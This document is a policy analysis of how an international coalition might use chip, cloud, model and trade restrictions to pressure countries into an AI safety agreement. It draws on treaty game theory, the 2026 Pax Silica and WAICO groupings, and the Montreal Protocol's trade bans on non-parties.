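In the model, governments care only about national economic welfare, and outsiders do not retaliate. Nordhaus proposes amending trade law to forbid retaliation, but an outsider that never agreed to the amendment might ignore it. Some governments do more to cut emissions than the model predicts. The European Union has charged its own industry for carbon since 2005, and for most of that time it had no carbon charge on imports.

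Other models give less encouraging results. *Forging a Global Environmental Agreement through Trade Sanctions on Free Riders?* (Eichner and Pethig, 2015) models two groups of countries that differ in fuel demand and in the damage they suffer. It finds that an embargo on free-riders could bring everyone in, but could also be unnecessary, ineffective or even counterproductive, depending partly on how different the groups are. *Trade sanctions in international environmental policy* gives one reason sanctions can impede cooperation. They make it cheaper for a country to act alone, and others may then leave the work to it.

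### Sharing benefits among members

To attract members, a coalition might offer them shares of its profits or computing power. Nordhaus leaves such payments out of his model because bargaining over them can break up a coalition. Suppose three countries gain 300 units by cooperating, agree to take 100 each, and can change the division by majority vote. Two of them can vote themselves 110 each and leave the third with 80. The third can then offer one of those two a better deal, and the bargaining can continue without end. An AI coalition could reduce the problem by fixing the shares in the treaty and making them hard to change.

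Barrett sees a different problem with rich countries paying poor ones to join, which is that someone has to make sure the rich countries keep paying. He still thinks fairness may require such payments. A country with little stake in the problem is not free-riding in the same way as one that benefits from the solution, and it would be hard to justify threatening it with sanctions without covering its costs. Many countries that build no advanced AI could argue that this applies to them.

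### When outsiders would believe the threat

A coalition that penalizes a country usually harms its own members too. Barrett points out that deterring a state takes a larger punishment when it has more to gain from breaking the rules, and that larger punishments do more harm to the countries imposing them, which makes the threat less believable. He concludes that cooperation is often hardest to achieve when it would do the most good.

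Trade restrictions can be an exception because of what Barrett calls "leakage". When members of an environmental treaty cut production of a harmful good, factories in non-member countries may expand to replace it. Restricting trade with those countries prevents some of this, so members have their own reasons to carry out the threat. Barrett thinks this is the main reason the threat was credible in the 1987 treaty on ozone-depleting chemicals.

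Exclusion in AI could be credible for similar reasons. An import ban would shield members' firms from unregulated competitors. Withholding chips costs the coalition's manufacturers sales, but it keeps hardware away from a rival, and the United States has accepted that cost in its restrictions on China. A threat to stop all trade with a large economy would be less credible, because it would hurt voters throughout the coalition. However, members that benefit from exclusion also have a reason to continue it after the outsider complies.

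Barrett argues that a treaty able to deter countries from staying out can also deter its members from cheating, because the worst a member can do is behave like a non-party, and the coalition already has a large enough punishment for that. This argument depends on the coalition detecting the cheating. Everyone can see who has not signed an AI agreement, but a member might train a banned model in secret. The invented state joined because staying out would have cost it 2.2% of GDP, counting the benefit it would miss. If the coalition caught only half of all violations, the state's expected loss from cheating would be 1.1%, well below the 2% it would save, so it would sign and then cheat.

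An agreement can also attract members by requiring little of them. Barrett notes that every country affected by a treaty negotiated by consensus may join it and still free-ride, because the terms require too little of anyone. An AI agreement with 150 members and a very high limit on training could look successful while changing almost nothing.

### Evidence on which treaties work

*International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, 2022) tests more broadly whether enforcement matters. In Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*, Hoffman writes that his team searched 11 databases and went through 24,096 records. They found 224 studies that measured treaties' effects and combined the results of the 82 suitable for statistical analysis. According to co-author Mathieu Poirier in Nautilus'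 *Do International Treaties Work?*, the analysis covered 53 treaties.

Poirier and Hoffman report in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* that treaties on trade and finance consistently achieved their aims, while treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian matters, shipping and security had no significant effect in the intended direction. Of the four design features compared (complaint procedures, oversight, transparency and enforcement), only enforcement was associated with better results outside trade and finance. Examples of enforcement include financial sanctions and expulsion from treaty bodies.

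Trade and finance treaties worked with or without enforcement. This may be because trade treaties reward their members directly with access to markets, so members need little further reason to comply. Nordhaus describes the international trading system as a club for this reason. Treaties that limit dangerous technology usually require sacrifices first, and an AI agreement would probably be more like these unless it offered substantial benefits.

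Benefits can also attract countries that won't comply. The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child had the worst results in the study, including an association with more child labour. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that repressive governments may sign human rights treaties for the diplomatic rewards and face few consequences for ignoring them. An AI coalition would run the same risk if it rewarded countries for signing without checking whether they complied.

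These findings support enforcement, but they are much weaker than evidence from an experiment. In their plan for the review, *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, Hoffman, Hughsam and colleagues (2016) expected to find no randomised trials, because nobody can assign treaties to countries at random. Treaties with enforcement may therefore appear more effective only because governments already meant to obey them. The review also combines very different treaties and outcomes by converting each result into a Z-statistic, which compares an estimated effect with its margin of uncertainty, so a high value does not necessarily mean a large effect. Many treaties have not been studied rigorously enough to show whether they worked.

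Poirier and Hoffman's examples of enforcement also apply to members that break a treaty, so they provide little evidence about penalties on countries that never joined. The studies found larger effects when they measured from a treaty's signing than from its ratification or entry into force. This could mean that negotiation and public attention produce much of the effect, and that penalties may matter less than the inequality implies. Treaties negotiated in smaller forums also seemed to do better. Poirier mentions groups of fewer than about five countries and suggests they may already have been like-minded.

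### States that no penalty would persuade

Some governments may see far more at stake in AI than trade. They might expect advanced AI to give them a decisive military advantage, or believe that they could not survive without matching their rivals. Suppose the invented state considers this worth 20% of GDP, although no government could really put a price on its survival. A complete and certain cut-off would cost it only 3%, and membership would bring a benefit of 1%. The combined 4% is far below 20%, so coercion would fail and the coalition could only try denial.

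In the inequality, substitution measures how much economic harm a state can avoid. Denial depends on whether substitution gives the state enough chips for one dangerous project. A country could suffer badly from exclusion and still equip a single large data centre.

Denial may still change the decision indirectly, by lowering the chance that staying out succeeds. Suppose compliance itself costs 1% of GDP, and the government sees a 15% chance that staying out would win it an advantage worth 20%. Joining then costs 4% in total, because the government also gives up an expected gain of 3%, and it would refuse the package worth 2.2%. If denial lowered the chance of success to 5%, the total cost would fall to 2% and the government would join. But if the restrictions led it to build its own chip industry, its chance of success might eventually recover.

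A government may also be reluctant to join because it fears that other members will cheat and take the lead. Larger penalties on outsiders don't reduce this fear, but inspections could if they gave the government good evidence that its rivals were complying.

A state that wants powerful AI may also fear the technology itself. If MIRI is right about superintelligence, there would be no advantage in building it first, and a government that believed this would protect itself by stopping. Even a moderate fear could change the decision. If a government saw a 5% chance that its own project would cause a loss worth 50% of GDP, giving up the project would avoid an expected loss of 2.5% of GDP. This would reduce the cost of joining in the example from 4% to 1.5%, and the package worth 2.2% would be enough without any denial.

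However, fear helps the coalition only if the government believes its own restraint would make it safer. If it expects others to build the technology anyway, it may decide to race, hoping to be more careful than they are. The argument for joining becomes much stronger once the leading developers have visibly stopped, because the government's own project is then one of the main remaining dangers. Governments may also disagree about the danger. Scholefield and colleagues note that experts differ on how likely or how near a loss of human control is, and a government that hopes to gain from AI may prefer the more reassuring estimates.

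Nordhaus did not model a catastrophe that begins at some threshold, but he suggests that various combinations of national efforts could keep the world below it, and that such an arrangement might survive one country leaving but not several countries coming and going. AI could be harder still, because countries can divide the work of cutting emissions, but if one AI project could cause the catastrophe, every state capable of such a project would have to refrain from it.

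## What a coalition could withhold, and where else outsiders could get it

A coalition can withhold only what its members control, and withholding it matters only if the outsider needs it and cannot soon get it elsewhere. The main candidates are chipmaking equipment, AI chips and memory, cloud computing, access to AI models, access to the members' own markets, investment and skilled people, and benefits that members share. Some restrictions take effect much faster than others. A government can cut a foreign company off from an AI model within a day, but a ban on chipmaking machines may take years to have much effect.

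### The chip supply chain

Companies such as Nvidia design AI chips but don't manufacture them. TSMC makes most of them in Taiwan, using ASML's machines to print the finest circuits onto silicon discs with light. American and Japanese companies make many of the factory's other machines. Each AI processor also needs high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside it and supply data fast enough to keep it busy. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly all of this memory. A packaging plant then joins the processor and memory into one unit, and other companies build the units into servers.

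A chokepoint is a step with so few suppliers that they can cut others off. Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025), in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, give ASML's machines and Nvidia's designs as examples. Belfield writes that many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies. By comparison, 6 to 59 manufacturers worldwide make each of the dual-use items that the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a group of governments that coordinate their nuclear exports, tries to control. AI chips should therefore be easier to deny than nuclear equipment, judging by the number of suppliers alone. But that number only indicates how hard a supplier would be to replace today, not whether the suppliers' governments would act together. Dennis and colleagues point out that the United States has needed the cooperation of Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea.

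The coalition could still work without some of these governments, as long as its members completely controlled at least one essential step in the supply chain. An excluded country could buy from any capable supplier outside the coalition, but it would still need suppliers for every other step. For example, if South Korea kept selling it memory while Taiwan and the United States withheld processors, the country would have no processors to use with that memory.

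Withholding equipment takes the longest to have an effect. A factory that already has its machines can keep making the same kinds of chips, although it needs spare parts and, for the most complex machines, visits from the manufacturer's engineers. If the coalition also refused to service the machines, output could suffer within months. Otherwise, withholding equipment mainly affects factories the outsider has not built yet. Equipment is also the hardest item to replace, because a rival would have to reproduce decades of work by ASML and its specialised suppliers. Withholding it early strengthens a later threat to withhold chips, since the outsider will find it harder to make its own.

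### Why installed chips keep working

An AI chip needs electricity and cooling, but it normally needs nothing from the company that sold it. It will therefore keep running after a cut-off unless it has a remote off switch of the kind Belfield proposes. The excluded country can no longer add chips or replace those that fail, so the effect is gradual.

Most of the damage to an outsider comes from falling behind. Belfield gives the computation used to train GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, as 2 × 10^25 FLOP, and thinks a run 10,000 times larger is possible by 2030, which would mean growth of about 3.7 times a year. The table compares a member whose training runs grow at this rate with an outsider that loses its chip supply when the two are equal. It assumes that a tenth of the outsider's chips fail each year, an invented figure. It also assumes that better algorithms let both sides do three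 times as much each year with the same chips, the rate Scher and colleagues cite.

| Years after the cut-off | Outsider's effective computing power | Member's effective computing power | Member's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | None |
| 1 | 2.7 | 11 | 4 times |
| 2 | 7.3 | 125 | 17 times |
| 3 | 20 | 1,400 | 71 times |

After three years the outsider is 71 times behind, but it can train a model with 20 times the effective computing power it had at the start. As with stockpiled chips, that may be enough to reach a fixed level of danger.

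The member's lead also depends on continuing to train larger models. If the coalition has agreed to stop, as MIRI proposes, the member's figure stays at 1 and the outsider passes it in the first year. Algorithms would probably improve more slowly if the leading developers had stopped, but a coalition that wanted a halt would still need to do more than stop selling to outsiders. It would also have to find out what they already owned.

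A complete cut-off also gives the outsider the strongest reason to make its own chips. Fudan University's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026) describes an alternative in which the seller limits how many chips it exports and how powerful they are. The outsider's manufacturers then have to compete with imports that are good enough for most customers, while the outsider stays behind the leaders. Critics cited in the article reply that such sales add to a rival's computing power. The critics have the better argument if a few large training runs are the main danger, because a government can reserve imported chips for those runs and still subsidise its own manufacturers.

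### Cloud computing and access to models

Cloud computing is much easier to withdraw. American and Chinese companies dominate the business, and Dennis and colleagues note that the two countries have far more computing power than any other. A provider can close an account at once. The customer then has to move its data and software to another provider or buy its own chips, which could take from weeks to many months.

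How easily an outsider could find another provider depends on how far the coalition's rules cover its chips abroad. The US rule of November 2026 requires suppliers to get a licence if a data centre anywhere gives companies from China and certain other countries more than a set amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), citing TechCrunch, puts this amount at about 750 H100 chips. If those chips were busy 40% of the time, they could perform 10^24 FLOP, the limit on training runs in MIRI's draft, in about 39 days. The rule would therefore permit a training run of that size, even though it may be strict enough to keep a rival from the frontier.

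The US rule can also apply to chips that are already installed. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a foreign data centre that begins renting them to restricted customers on this scale needs new authorisation. The US government cannot switch the chips off, but it can refuse the owner more of them, which gives it some influence over how they are used for as long as the owner wants to expand.

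Access to the most advanced models can end even faster. Customers usually reach these models through an application or an API, a connection that lets their software send requests to the developer's servers. The National reported that in June 2026 the US Commerce Department forced the American developer Anthropic to disable two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals. Anthropic said the reason was the risk that the models could be compromised and fall into the wrong hands. The order made no exception for allies, so it gave every foreign customer a reason to keep an alternative ready.

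The United States now relies less on standing rules to control model weights, the trained parameters of an AI model. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department removed a specific export control on weights in November, along with the rest of a 2025 rule that it had never enforced. Developers still have strong commercial reasons to keep valuable weights secret. A coalition that wanted to withhold weights from outsiders would need a rule that also covered theft and deliberate publication, because either would permanently end its ability to withhold them.

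### Open-weight models as a substitute

An outsider that loses access to a closed model can download an open-weight one. A Reuters report in The Indian Express describes Chinese open-weight models as rapidly gaining on OpenAI's and Anthropic's proprietary systems. If the US lead over China is about seven months, as Finke puts it, a country that had to rely on Chinese open-weight models might fall back to roughly what American models could do seven months earlier. The loss could be larger if Chinese companies keep their best models closed.

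A delay of some months in getting access to a model is an inconvenience for most businesses, but it could matter much more to an army or to a company defending itself against AI-assisted hackers. Withholding access is therefore a weak way to damage an economy. It can still delay the spread of a dangerous capability, and that may be enough if defenders use the time to repair their systems.

A country that downloads a model still needs chips to run it. Dennis and colleagues point out that running an open-weight model can be expensive, so a country short of chips might be able to serve a ministry or a research institute but not its whole population. Cutting off chips and models together would do more economic harm than cutting off either alone, but it would do little to stop a small group that needs only one copy of a model for an attack.

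The supply of new open-weight models could also shrink. According to the Reuters report, Beijing is considering restrictions on overseas access to some of China's leading models. A coalition that included China and the United States could forbid the publication of the most capable models, leaving outsiders with the copies they already had. Those copies would become outdated if members kept developing better models, but would remain close to the best available if members halted development.

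### Markets, investment and skilled people

A ban on AI products from outsiders would hurt their exporters as soon as it took effect. The coalition could withhold more if its members represented more of the world's spending, so the United States and the European Union would matter more than a dozen small countries. An excluded company could look for customers elsewhere, but would probably have to accept lower prices. A developer that gives its models away has fewer sales to lose, but it may earn money by running them for customers, and it would lose influence if coalition companies stopped building on them.

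Withholding investment is harder to use as a threat, because many countries with AI ambitions have money of their own. The United Arab Emirates has even paid to get closer to the American industry. According to Fudan University, it committed about $1.4 trillion to American energy and AI projects over a decade and accepted US security conditions, which included removing equipment from the Chinese company Huawei. In 2025, the United States approved exports of chips equivalent to up to 35,000 Nvidia Blackwells to two companies, one in the UAE and one in Saudi Arabia. The investment pledge may have had several motives, but the security conditions are some of the better evidence that a government will change its conduct to get chips. But those conditions concerned American rivalry with China and did not require the UAE to limit its AI development.

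Losing foreign investment would hurt a poorer country more, but slowly, as companies cancelled data centres and start-ups failed to raise money. The country could turn to China or the Gulf states for replacement funds, though some of those would come with conditions too.

Restrictions on people could strengthen an excluded country's AI industry. Dennis and colleagues cite a 2022 finding that only about a fifth of AI researchers trained in India stayed there. If the coalition refused visas to researchers from an excluded country, more of them would remain at home. The coalition would probably weaken that country's AI industry more by offering them well-paid jobs abroad, which is close to what MIRI suggests for former AI developers. Ending university exchanges and joint projects would deny the country some knowledge, but the effect would take years to appear, and published research would remain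 available.

### Benefits reserved for members

Members could also offer something that outsiders never had. Dennis and colleagues describe three broad approaches: sharing the resources used to develop AI, access to finished systems, and the money made from AI.

Computing power is the resource most relevant to an AI coalition. Governments could build a shared pool, as European countries pooled resources for particle physics at CERN, or subsidise cloud computing for developers in poorer countries. Such help is less useful where engineers, data or electricity are scarce, and it could backfire. Dennis and colleagues cite models in which sharing AI technology narrows a lagging country's gap with the leader and so encourages it to join a race it would otherwise have avoided. Supervised clusters like those MIRI proposes would reduce this risk.

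Access to finished models would reach more people. In January 2025, a ChatGPT Plus subscription cost $20 a month everywhere. That is $240 a year, at least a fifth of the average annual income in low-income countries. Governments could subsidise the price, or companies could charge less in poorer countries, although people in richer countries might disguise their location to get the discount. Many people would gain nothing directly, since only 37% of the population of sub-Saharan Africa was online in 2023.

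A coalition could also distribute money, which recipients could spend on schools or power stations if they had no use for AI. Dennis and colleagues discuss a global fund and the Windfall Clause, a promise by AI companies to donate part of their profits above a very high level. The record on foreign aid supports Barrett's concern that rich countries might stop paying. The United Nations has long asked rich countries to give 0.7% of national income in aid, but only 5 of the 31 countries in the OECD's 2023 figures gave more than that.

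None of these benefits would attract members if markets already supplied them. A country has little reason to join for cheap access to a model that anyone can download. Members could make the offer more valuable by restricting what outsiders can buy, and Dennis and colleagues warn that powerful states might introduce new controls just so they could offer to ease them. The benefit would then amount to a penalty for not joining, and a government would have reason to resent having to join to get something it could previously buy.

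If a member later breaks the rules, the coalition can close its account on a shared cluster, end a subsidy or stop annual payments, but it cannot recall downloaded weights, engineers' training or money that the member's government has already spent. Chips keep working after delivery unless the manufacturer built in a means of control. A coalition would therefore do better to offer cloud access and regular payments than to hand over hardware or a large sum at the start.

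Recipients can see this too. Dennis and colleagues describe how a country might come to rely on foreign AI for public services and then be threatened with losing access unless it adopted an unrelated policy. The benefits that are safest for the coalition to give are therefore the least attractive to governments that want independence. The coalition could make its offer more attractive, and keep most of its leverage, by promising to withdraw access only for specified violations and after an agreed procedure.

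The table summarises the options. Its entries on speed and replacement are rough judgements. A large country such as China could replace most of the withheld items sooner than a small country could.

| What members withhold | Who controls it now | How soon the loss hurts | How easily an outsider can replace it | Can members take it back later? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chipmaking equipment | Dutch, Japanese and American companies | Years, or months if servicing also stops | Very hard at the leading edge | No, but they can refuse parts and repairs |
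| AI chips and memory | Designers mainly in the US, and manufacturers in Taiwan, South Korea and the US | Gradually, from the next planned expansion | Hard, except from China or smugglers | Not usually, unless the chips have remote controls |
| Cloud computing | Mainly American and Chinese companies | Days to weeks | Moderately hard if rules follow the chips | Yes |
| Closed AI models | A few developers, mostly American | At once | Fairly easy, with some loss of quality | Yes, but not if the weights have leaked |
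| The members' markets | Member governments | At once for exporters | Depends on customers elsewhere | Yes |
| Investment and skilled people | Investors, employers and universities in richer countries | Months to years | Easy for rich states, harder for poor ones | Future funding and visas only |
| Shared benefits | Whoever pays for them | Depends on how much the country relies on them | Depends on what markets and rivals offer | Services and future payments only |

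### Two competing groups in 2026

The United States has begun to organise suppliers into a group that could one day use several of these levers together. It launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to secure supplies for the AI industry, from minerals and energy to chips and models. In the *Pax Silica Declaration*, participants promise to cooperate on investment and on enforcing their own rules for sensitive technology. They also say they will try to give trusted partners access to the full range of AI technology. The declaration sets no limits on training AI models and includes no inspections or penalties.

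The group grew quickly. At a summit in June 2026, Argentina, Germany, the Netherlands, Chile, Costa Rica, Greece, Kazakhstan, Panama and the European Union joined, according to The Free Press Journal's *US Launches Pax Silica Initiative To Strengthen Cooperation In AI*. The United States also announced Pax Pass, a system that will speed trusted shipments of AI goods through Panama, and promised $50 million for it. Members could easily withhold this benefit from others, although faster customs clearance is worth much less than a supply of chips.

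The National reported that 35 countries signed a statement on AI opportunity at the same summit. Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state in charge of Pax Silica, said governments should not approach AI "primarily through the lens of restriction". In a talk at the Hudson Institute, he presented Pax Silica as part of an effort to win the AI race. A government could therefore be a fully cooperative member of the group while training AI systems of any size.

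China created a rival body in July. Twenty-nine countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). The founders included Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan and Kazakhstan, and The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* also lists Brazil, Serbia and Cuba. Iran, Vietnam and several others signed two weeks later, according to Fudan University (2026). In November, China became the first country to ratify the agreement, according to Brasil de Fato's *China é o primeiro país a ratificar criação de Organização Mundial* (2026).

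WAICO's stated aims include making AI safe and fair, but its work is mainly cooperation and development. Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, lists benefits that China is offering alongside WAICO: 5,000 places on AI training programmes for developing countries over five years, regional cooperation centres, and an AI weather-warning system for 30 countries. China appears to offer these to developing countries in general, so a government might be able to get them without joining WAICO. They are useful but would not replace a large supply of advanced chips. China's open-weight models, which are available to anyone, are probably a more important attraction.

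Kazakhstan joined the US-led Pax Silica and the Chinese-led WAICO within about three weeks of each other. It was the only one of Pax Silica's 25 signatories that also belonged to WAICO. RUSI's *Why Kazakhstan Joined Both the American and Chinese AI Initiatives* (2026), a commentary from a British defence think tank, explains that the country wants technology from both superpowers and a say in the rules. Dual membership is sensible insurance for a country that makes neither chips nor leading models, because if one side cuts it off, it can turn to the other.

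US officials drafted a letter to prevent this. According to the Reuters report, the State Department addressed it to the 35 signatories of the June statement and warned that they could not belong to both Pax Silica and conflicting initiatives. "To be part of everything is to be part of nothing," the officials wrote. The draft was undated, and Reuters could not establish when they planned to send it or whether they would change it first. RFE/RL's *In US-China AI Race, Kazakhstan Faces Pressure To Pick A Side* describes the position this puts Kazakhstan in, as the only country known to be in both groups. The United States had welcomed Kazakhstan partly for its minerals, so expelling it would also hurt the other members.

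The letter clearly proposes excluding countries, but it tests their loyalty. Countries would have to leave Pax Silica if they stayed in WAICO, however strict their AI safety laws, and could remain without any such laws if they avoided WAICO. A future AI agreement could use the same institutions with a different test. Its backers would first have to persuade governments that the test had really changed, and the countries in WAICO would have good reason to doubt it.

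On 15 November, the United States and nine other Pax Silica members signed the San Francisco Declaration. The text, which Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) reprints from the State Department, describes the technologies and infrastructure that the signatories want to protect from "hostile actors". They resolved to create working groups, for which the State Department lists five proposed subjects, including supply chains and security. The declaration uses "super intelligence", the US government's current term for AI in general, and according to a footnote, some participants mean artificial intelligence by it. The signatories have not agreed to restrain the development of superintelligence in MIRI's sense.

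The declaration's signatories also don't make up a full supplier coalition. The United States, Japan and South Korea signed, along with Australia, India, Israel, Qatar, Singapore, the UAE and the United Kingdom. Taiwan did not sign, and neither did the Netherlands, although it had joined Pax Silica in June. The declaration therefore doesn't cover the ASML machines and TSMC factories that Belfield's plan depends on, even if the Dutch and Taiwanese governments cooperate with Washington in other ways.

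Signing did not guarantee access to chips either. The day after the ceremony, the Commerce Department released its new rule, which requires licences for advanced chips going to Singapore and, with exceptions for approved companies, the UAE. Holland & Knight adds that some chip designers based in Israel would face immediate disruption. A licence requirement is much milder than a ban, and the US government was worried about chips reaching China through third countries. Still, the rule affected three signatories, and joining is less valuable if it does not exempt members from new controls.

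### Retaliation with minerals

An excluded country may also control something the coalition needs. China has near-monopolies over critical minerals, and Reuters reports that it used them to retaliate in the tariff war President Trump began in 2025. China is strongest in refining. Many countries have deposits, but companies often send the ore to China because few other places can process it on a large scale.

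Cutting off minerals can do harm sooner than cutting off chips, because installed chips run for years, whereas a factory has to stop when its stocks of materials run out. If the coalition and China cut each other off on the same day, some of the coalition's factories could be affected before China's data centres. With large stockpiles, China's data centres would be affected first, and the stockpiles would cost little compared with idle chip factories.

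An episode in late 2025 suggests that the threat can work. On 29 September, the United States introduced a rule extending its export restrictions to companies at least half owned by firms on its restricted lists. Ten days later, China announced sweeping controls on rare earths, metals used in powerful magnets and many electronic products. After trade talks, China paused those controls and the United States suspended its rule until 10 November 2026 (Swanson 2025, *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" For One Year*). The talks also covered tariffs and other trade, so the rare earth controls may not have been the only reason for the US suspension.

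A coalition would be safer if it developed other sources of minerals before excluding a major supplier, and Pax Silica is partly meant to reduce dependence on such suppliers. However, new mines and refineries take years to build, and private investors may hesitate because China could lower its prices and bankrupt them. Governments might have to guarantee a minimum price or buy the output themselves, which would add to the cost of exclusion.

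Few outsiders could retaliate on this scale. For a coalition led by American allies, the danger would come mainly from China, whose AI industry it would most want to restrain. If China were a founding member, as MIRI proposes, its refineries would no longer be a threat to the coalition, and members could withhold refined minerals from countries trying to build their own chip industries.

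## Treaties that ban trade with non-parties

Neither Pax Silica nor WAICO requires its members to restrict trade with countries that ignore AI safety. By contrast, the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer, agreed in September 1987, bans its members from trading the chemicals it limits with non-members. Every country eventually joined, which makes the protocol the most encouraging precedent for an exclusion rule in AI, although the trade ban was only one of several reasons to join.

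The treaty mainly targeted chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which were then common in refrigerators, spray cans and insulating foam. CFCs released anywhere on Earth destroy the ozone in the upper atmosphere that shields people from ultraviolet light. The treaty also limited halons, related chemicals used in fire extinguishers. It could take effect only after at least 11 countries that together accounted for two-thirds of world consumption had ratified it. This minimum-participation clause depended on consumption as well as the number of countries, so small countries could not satisfy it alone. The treaty took effect on 1 January 1989.

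### What Article 4 bans

Article 4 of the Montreal Protocol sets the rules on trade with non-parties. The first rule gave parties a year, until 1 January 1990, to stop importing CFCs and halons from non-parties.

The export ban came later and was originally meant to cover only developing-country parties. The original text of *Article 4*, published by the treaty's Ozone Secretariat, required them to stop exporting to non-parties from 1 January 1993. Richer parties could keep exporting, but from that date they could no longer subtract those exports when calculating their own consumption, so each tonne sold to a non-party would use up part of the seller's national limit. An amendment agreed in London in 1990 replaced this with an export ban for every party from the same date.

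Article 4 also covers products that contain the chemicals. In 1991 the parties adopted a list of these products that included refrigerators, car air conditioners, spray cans and insulation boards. Any party that had not objected to the list had to ban imports of these products from non-parties within a year of the list taking effect. This put much more trade at risk. A country that made all its own CFCs could ignore a ban on the chemicals, but it would lose customers if it also exported refrigerators.

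Finally, the parties had to consider restricting products made with CFCs but not containing them. Electronics factories, for example, cleaned circuit boards with a CFC solvent that left no trace in the finished product, so an inspector could not easily tell whether it had been used. The parties had until 1 January 1994 to decide whether a ban was feasible. In *Decision V/17*, they concluded that it was not feasible "at this stage" and asked their technical panel to keep reviewing the question, but no ban followed. Trager and colleagues' proposed ban on goods with uncertified AI in their supply chains would face the same inspection problem, and it is much more complex than the ban the ozone treaty's parties abandoned.

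Article 4 also requires parties to discourage exports to non-parties of technology for making or using the chemicals, and bars new subsidies, credits or insurance for exports that would help a non-party produce them. Both rules exempt equipment that recycles or destroys the chemicals and technology that helps develop alternatives. An AI coalition could copy this by refusing to sell chips to outsiders while still giving them tools to test models for dangerous behaviour.

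### Exemptions for countries that comply without joining

A non-party can be exempted from the trade bans if a meeting of the parties finds that it fully complies with the treaty's limits and trade rules, and if it has submitted data showing this. The 1987 text exempted only imports from the non-party, but the current text also covers exports to it.

One early exemption, in *Decision IV/17B*, covered Colombia from 1 January 1993 until the treaty took effect there. At the same meeting, in November 1992, the parties offered other non-parties a provisional exemption from the export ban. To qualify under *Decision IV/17C*, a government only had to declare by 31 March 1993 that it was in full compliance and send supporting data.

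A year later the parties became stricter, extending the exemption in *Decision V/3* only for Malta, Jordan, Poland and Turkey, which were still completing their ratification of the London amendment. All four had to send another year of data by 31 March 1994 for a committee to examine. The exemption mainly helped governments that meant to join but had slow legislatures. It also let the coalition avoid penalising countries that were already complying.

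The Protocol defines non-parties in an unusually useful way. When an amendment adds chemicals, a country that has not accepted the new limits counts as a non-party for those chemicals, even if it joined the original treaty decades ago. By September 1999, 170 states had joined the Protocol, but only 136 had accepted the London amendment and 99 had accepted a further one from 1992. The remaining states faced trade bans on the newer chemicals until they accepted the amendments, which all of them eventually did.

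### Extra time, money and alternatives

The Montreal Protocol combined its trade bans with help for developing countries. Article 5 let those with low consumption delay their own cuts for ten years. The London amendment then created the Multilateral Fund, through which richer parties pay developing countries' extra costs of switching to other chemicals. A refrigerator factory might receive money for new equipment, and a government might receive money to train customs officers and technicians.

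*Who will win the ozone game?*, a game-theory analysis of the Protocol, considers the ten-year grace period a source of instability because a country could join, keep its access to trade, and build up a CFC industry that it would later be reluctant to close. It also argues that developing countries had strong leverage to demand money but did not fully use it.

China and India knew they had bargaining power and stayed out until the fund existed. Both had huge populations that were just beginning to buy refrigerators, and both could make their own CFCs. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. For countries like these, the money probably mattered more than the trade ban, because they could have supplied their home markets without importing CFCs.

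The fund is still paying out money, but its budget has fallen. KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026) reports that the fund received a record $965 million for 2024–2026, and that the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, estimated it would need between $1.23 billion and $1.69 billion for the following three years. In November 2026 the parties agreed on $695 million, of which $335 million was carried over from earlier years, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda*. Barrett's worry that rich countries might stop paying seems reasonable even for the most successful environmental treaty.

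Compliance would have cost far more without alternatives to CFCs. A few large chemical companies made most of the world's supply, and they expected to sell the replacements too. Dugoua (2021) reports that CFC production and consumption fell by more than 80% within a decade of the treaty. By her more cautious estimate, the treaty increased patents on the replacements by about 135% and scientific articles about them by 180%. The alternatives that made compliance easier were therefore partly a result of the treaty, because firms had a reason to develop them once they knew that governments would close the market for CFCs.

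### Did the trade ban bring countries in?

Twenty-four countries and the European Economic Community signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987, and by 2009 every UN member had joined. It is hard to identify why they joined, because no country stayed out permanently to serve as a comparison.

Barrett gives much of the credit to the trade ban, which limited leakage to factories in non-parties. Each new member also made it more expensive to remain outside. South Korea fits his account well. It exported refrigerators, cars and electronics and had plans to make more CFCs, but it joined in 1992, before the bans on exports and products took effect. On this view, the parties had little need to use the ban because the threat had already persuaded countries to join. However, trade statistics would look much the same if countries had joined for other reasons.

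The statistical evidence is less favourable to Barrett. Beron, Murdoch and Vijverberg (2003), in *Why Cooperate?*, analysed countries' decisions to ratify using a correlated probit, a model that estimates the chance of a yes-or-no decision from a country's characteristics and tests whether countries' decisions depend on one another. If the trade ban had worked as Barrett describes, a country should have been more likely to ratify when its main trading partners did. Beron and colleagues found little evidence of this. They also rejected free-riding as the reason some countries did not ratify, and concluded that most nations acted without regard for what others did.

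This weakens the idea of a tipping point, but the ban may still have had an effect. If governments expected the United States, Europe and Japan to take part, they would all have faced much the same threat from the start. That threat could have influenced every country without creating a difference between those whose partners had ratified and those whose partners had not.

Wagner (2016), in *Estimating Strategic Models of International Treaty Formation*, studied when countries joined treaties as well as whether they did. In his model, governments decide in each period whether to join, and the benefit of membership grows over time. One country's decision to join can speed up others' decisions, as a trade ban should, or slow them down if those others would rather free-ride. He used ratification dates to estimate the direction and strength of this influence for the Montreal Protocol and for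 two sets of trade and investment treaties. This kind of method can detect that countries follow one another, but it is harder to use it to find out why. Early members of the Protocol made replacement chemicals cheaper for later members, which would also have sped up joining.

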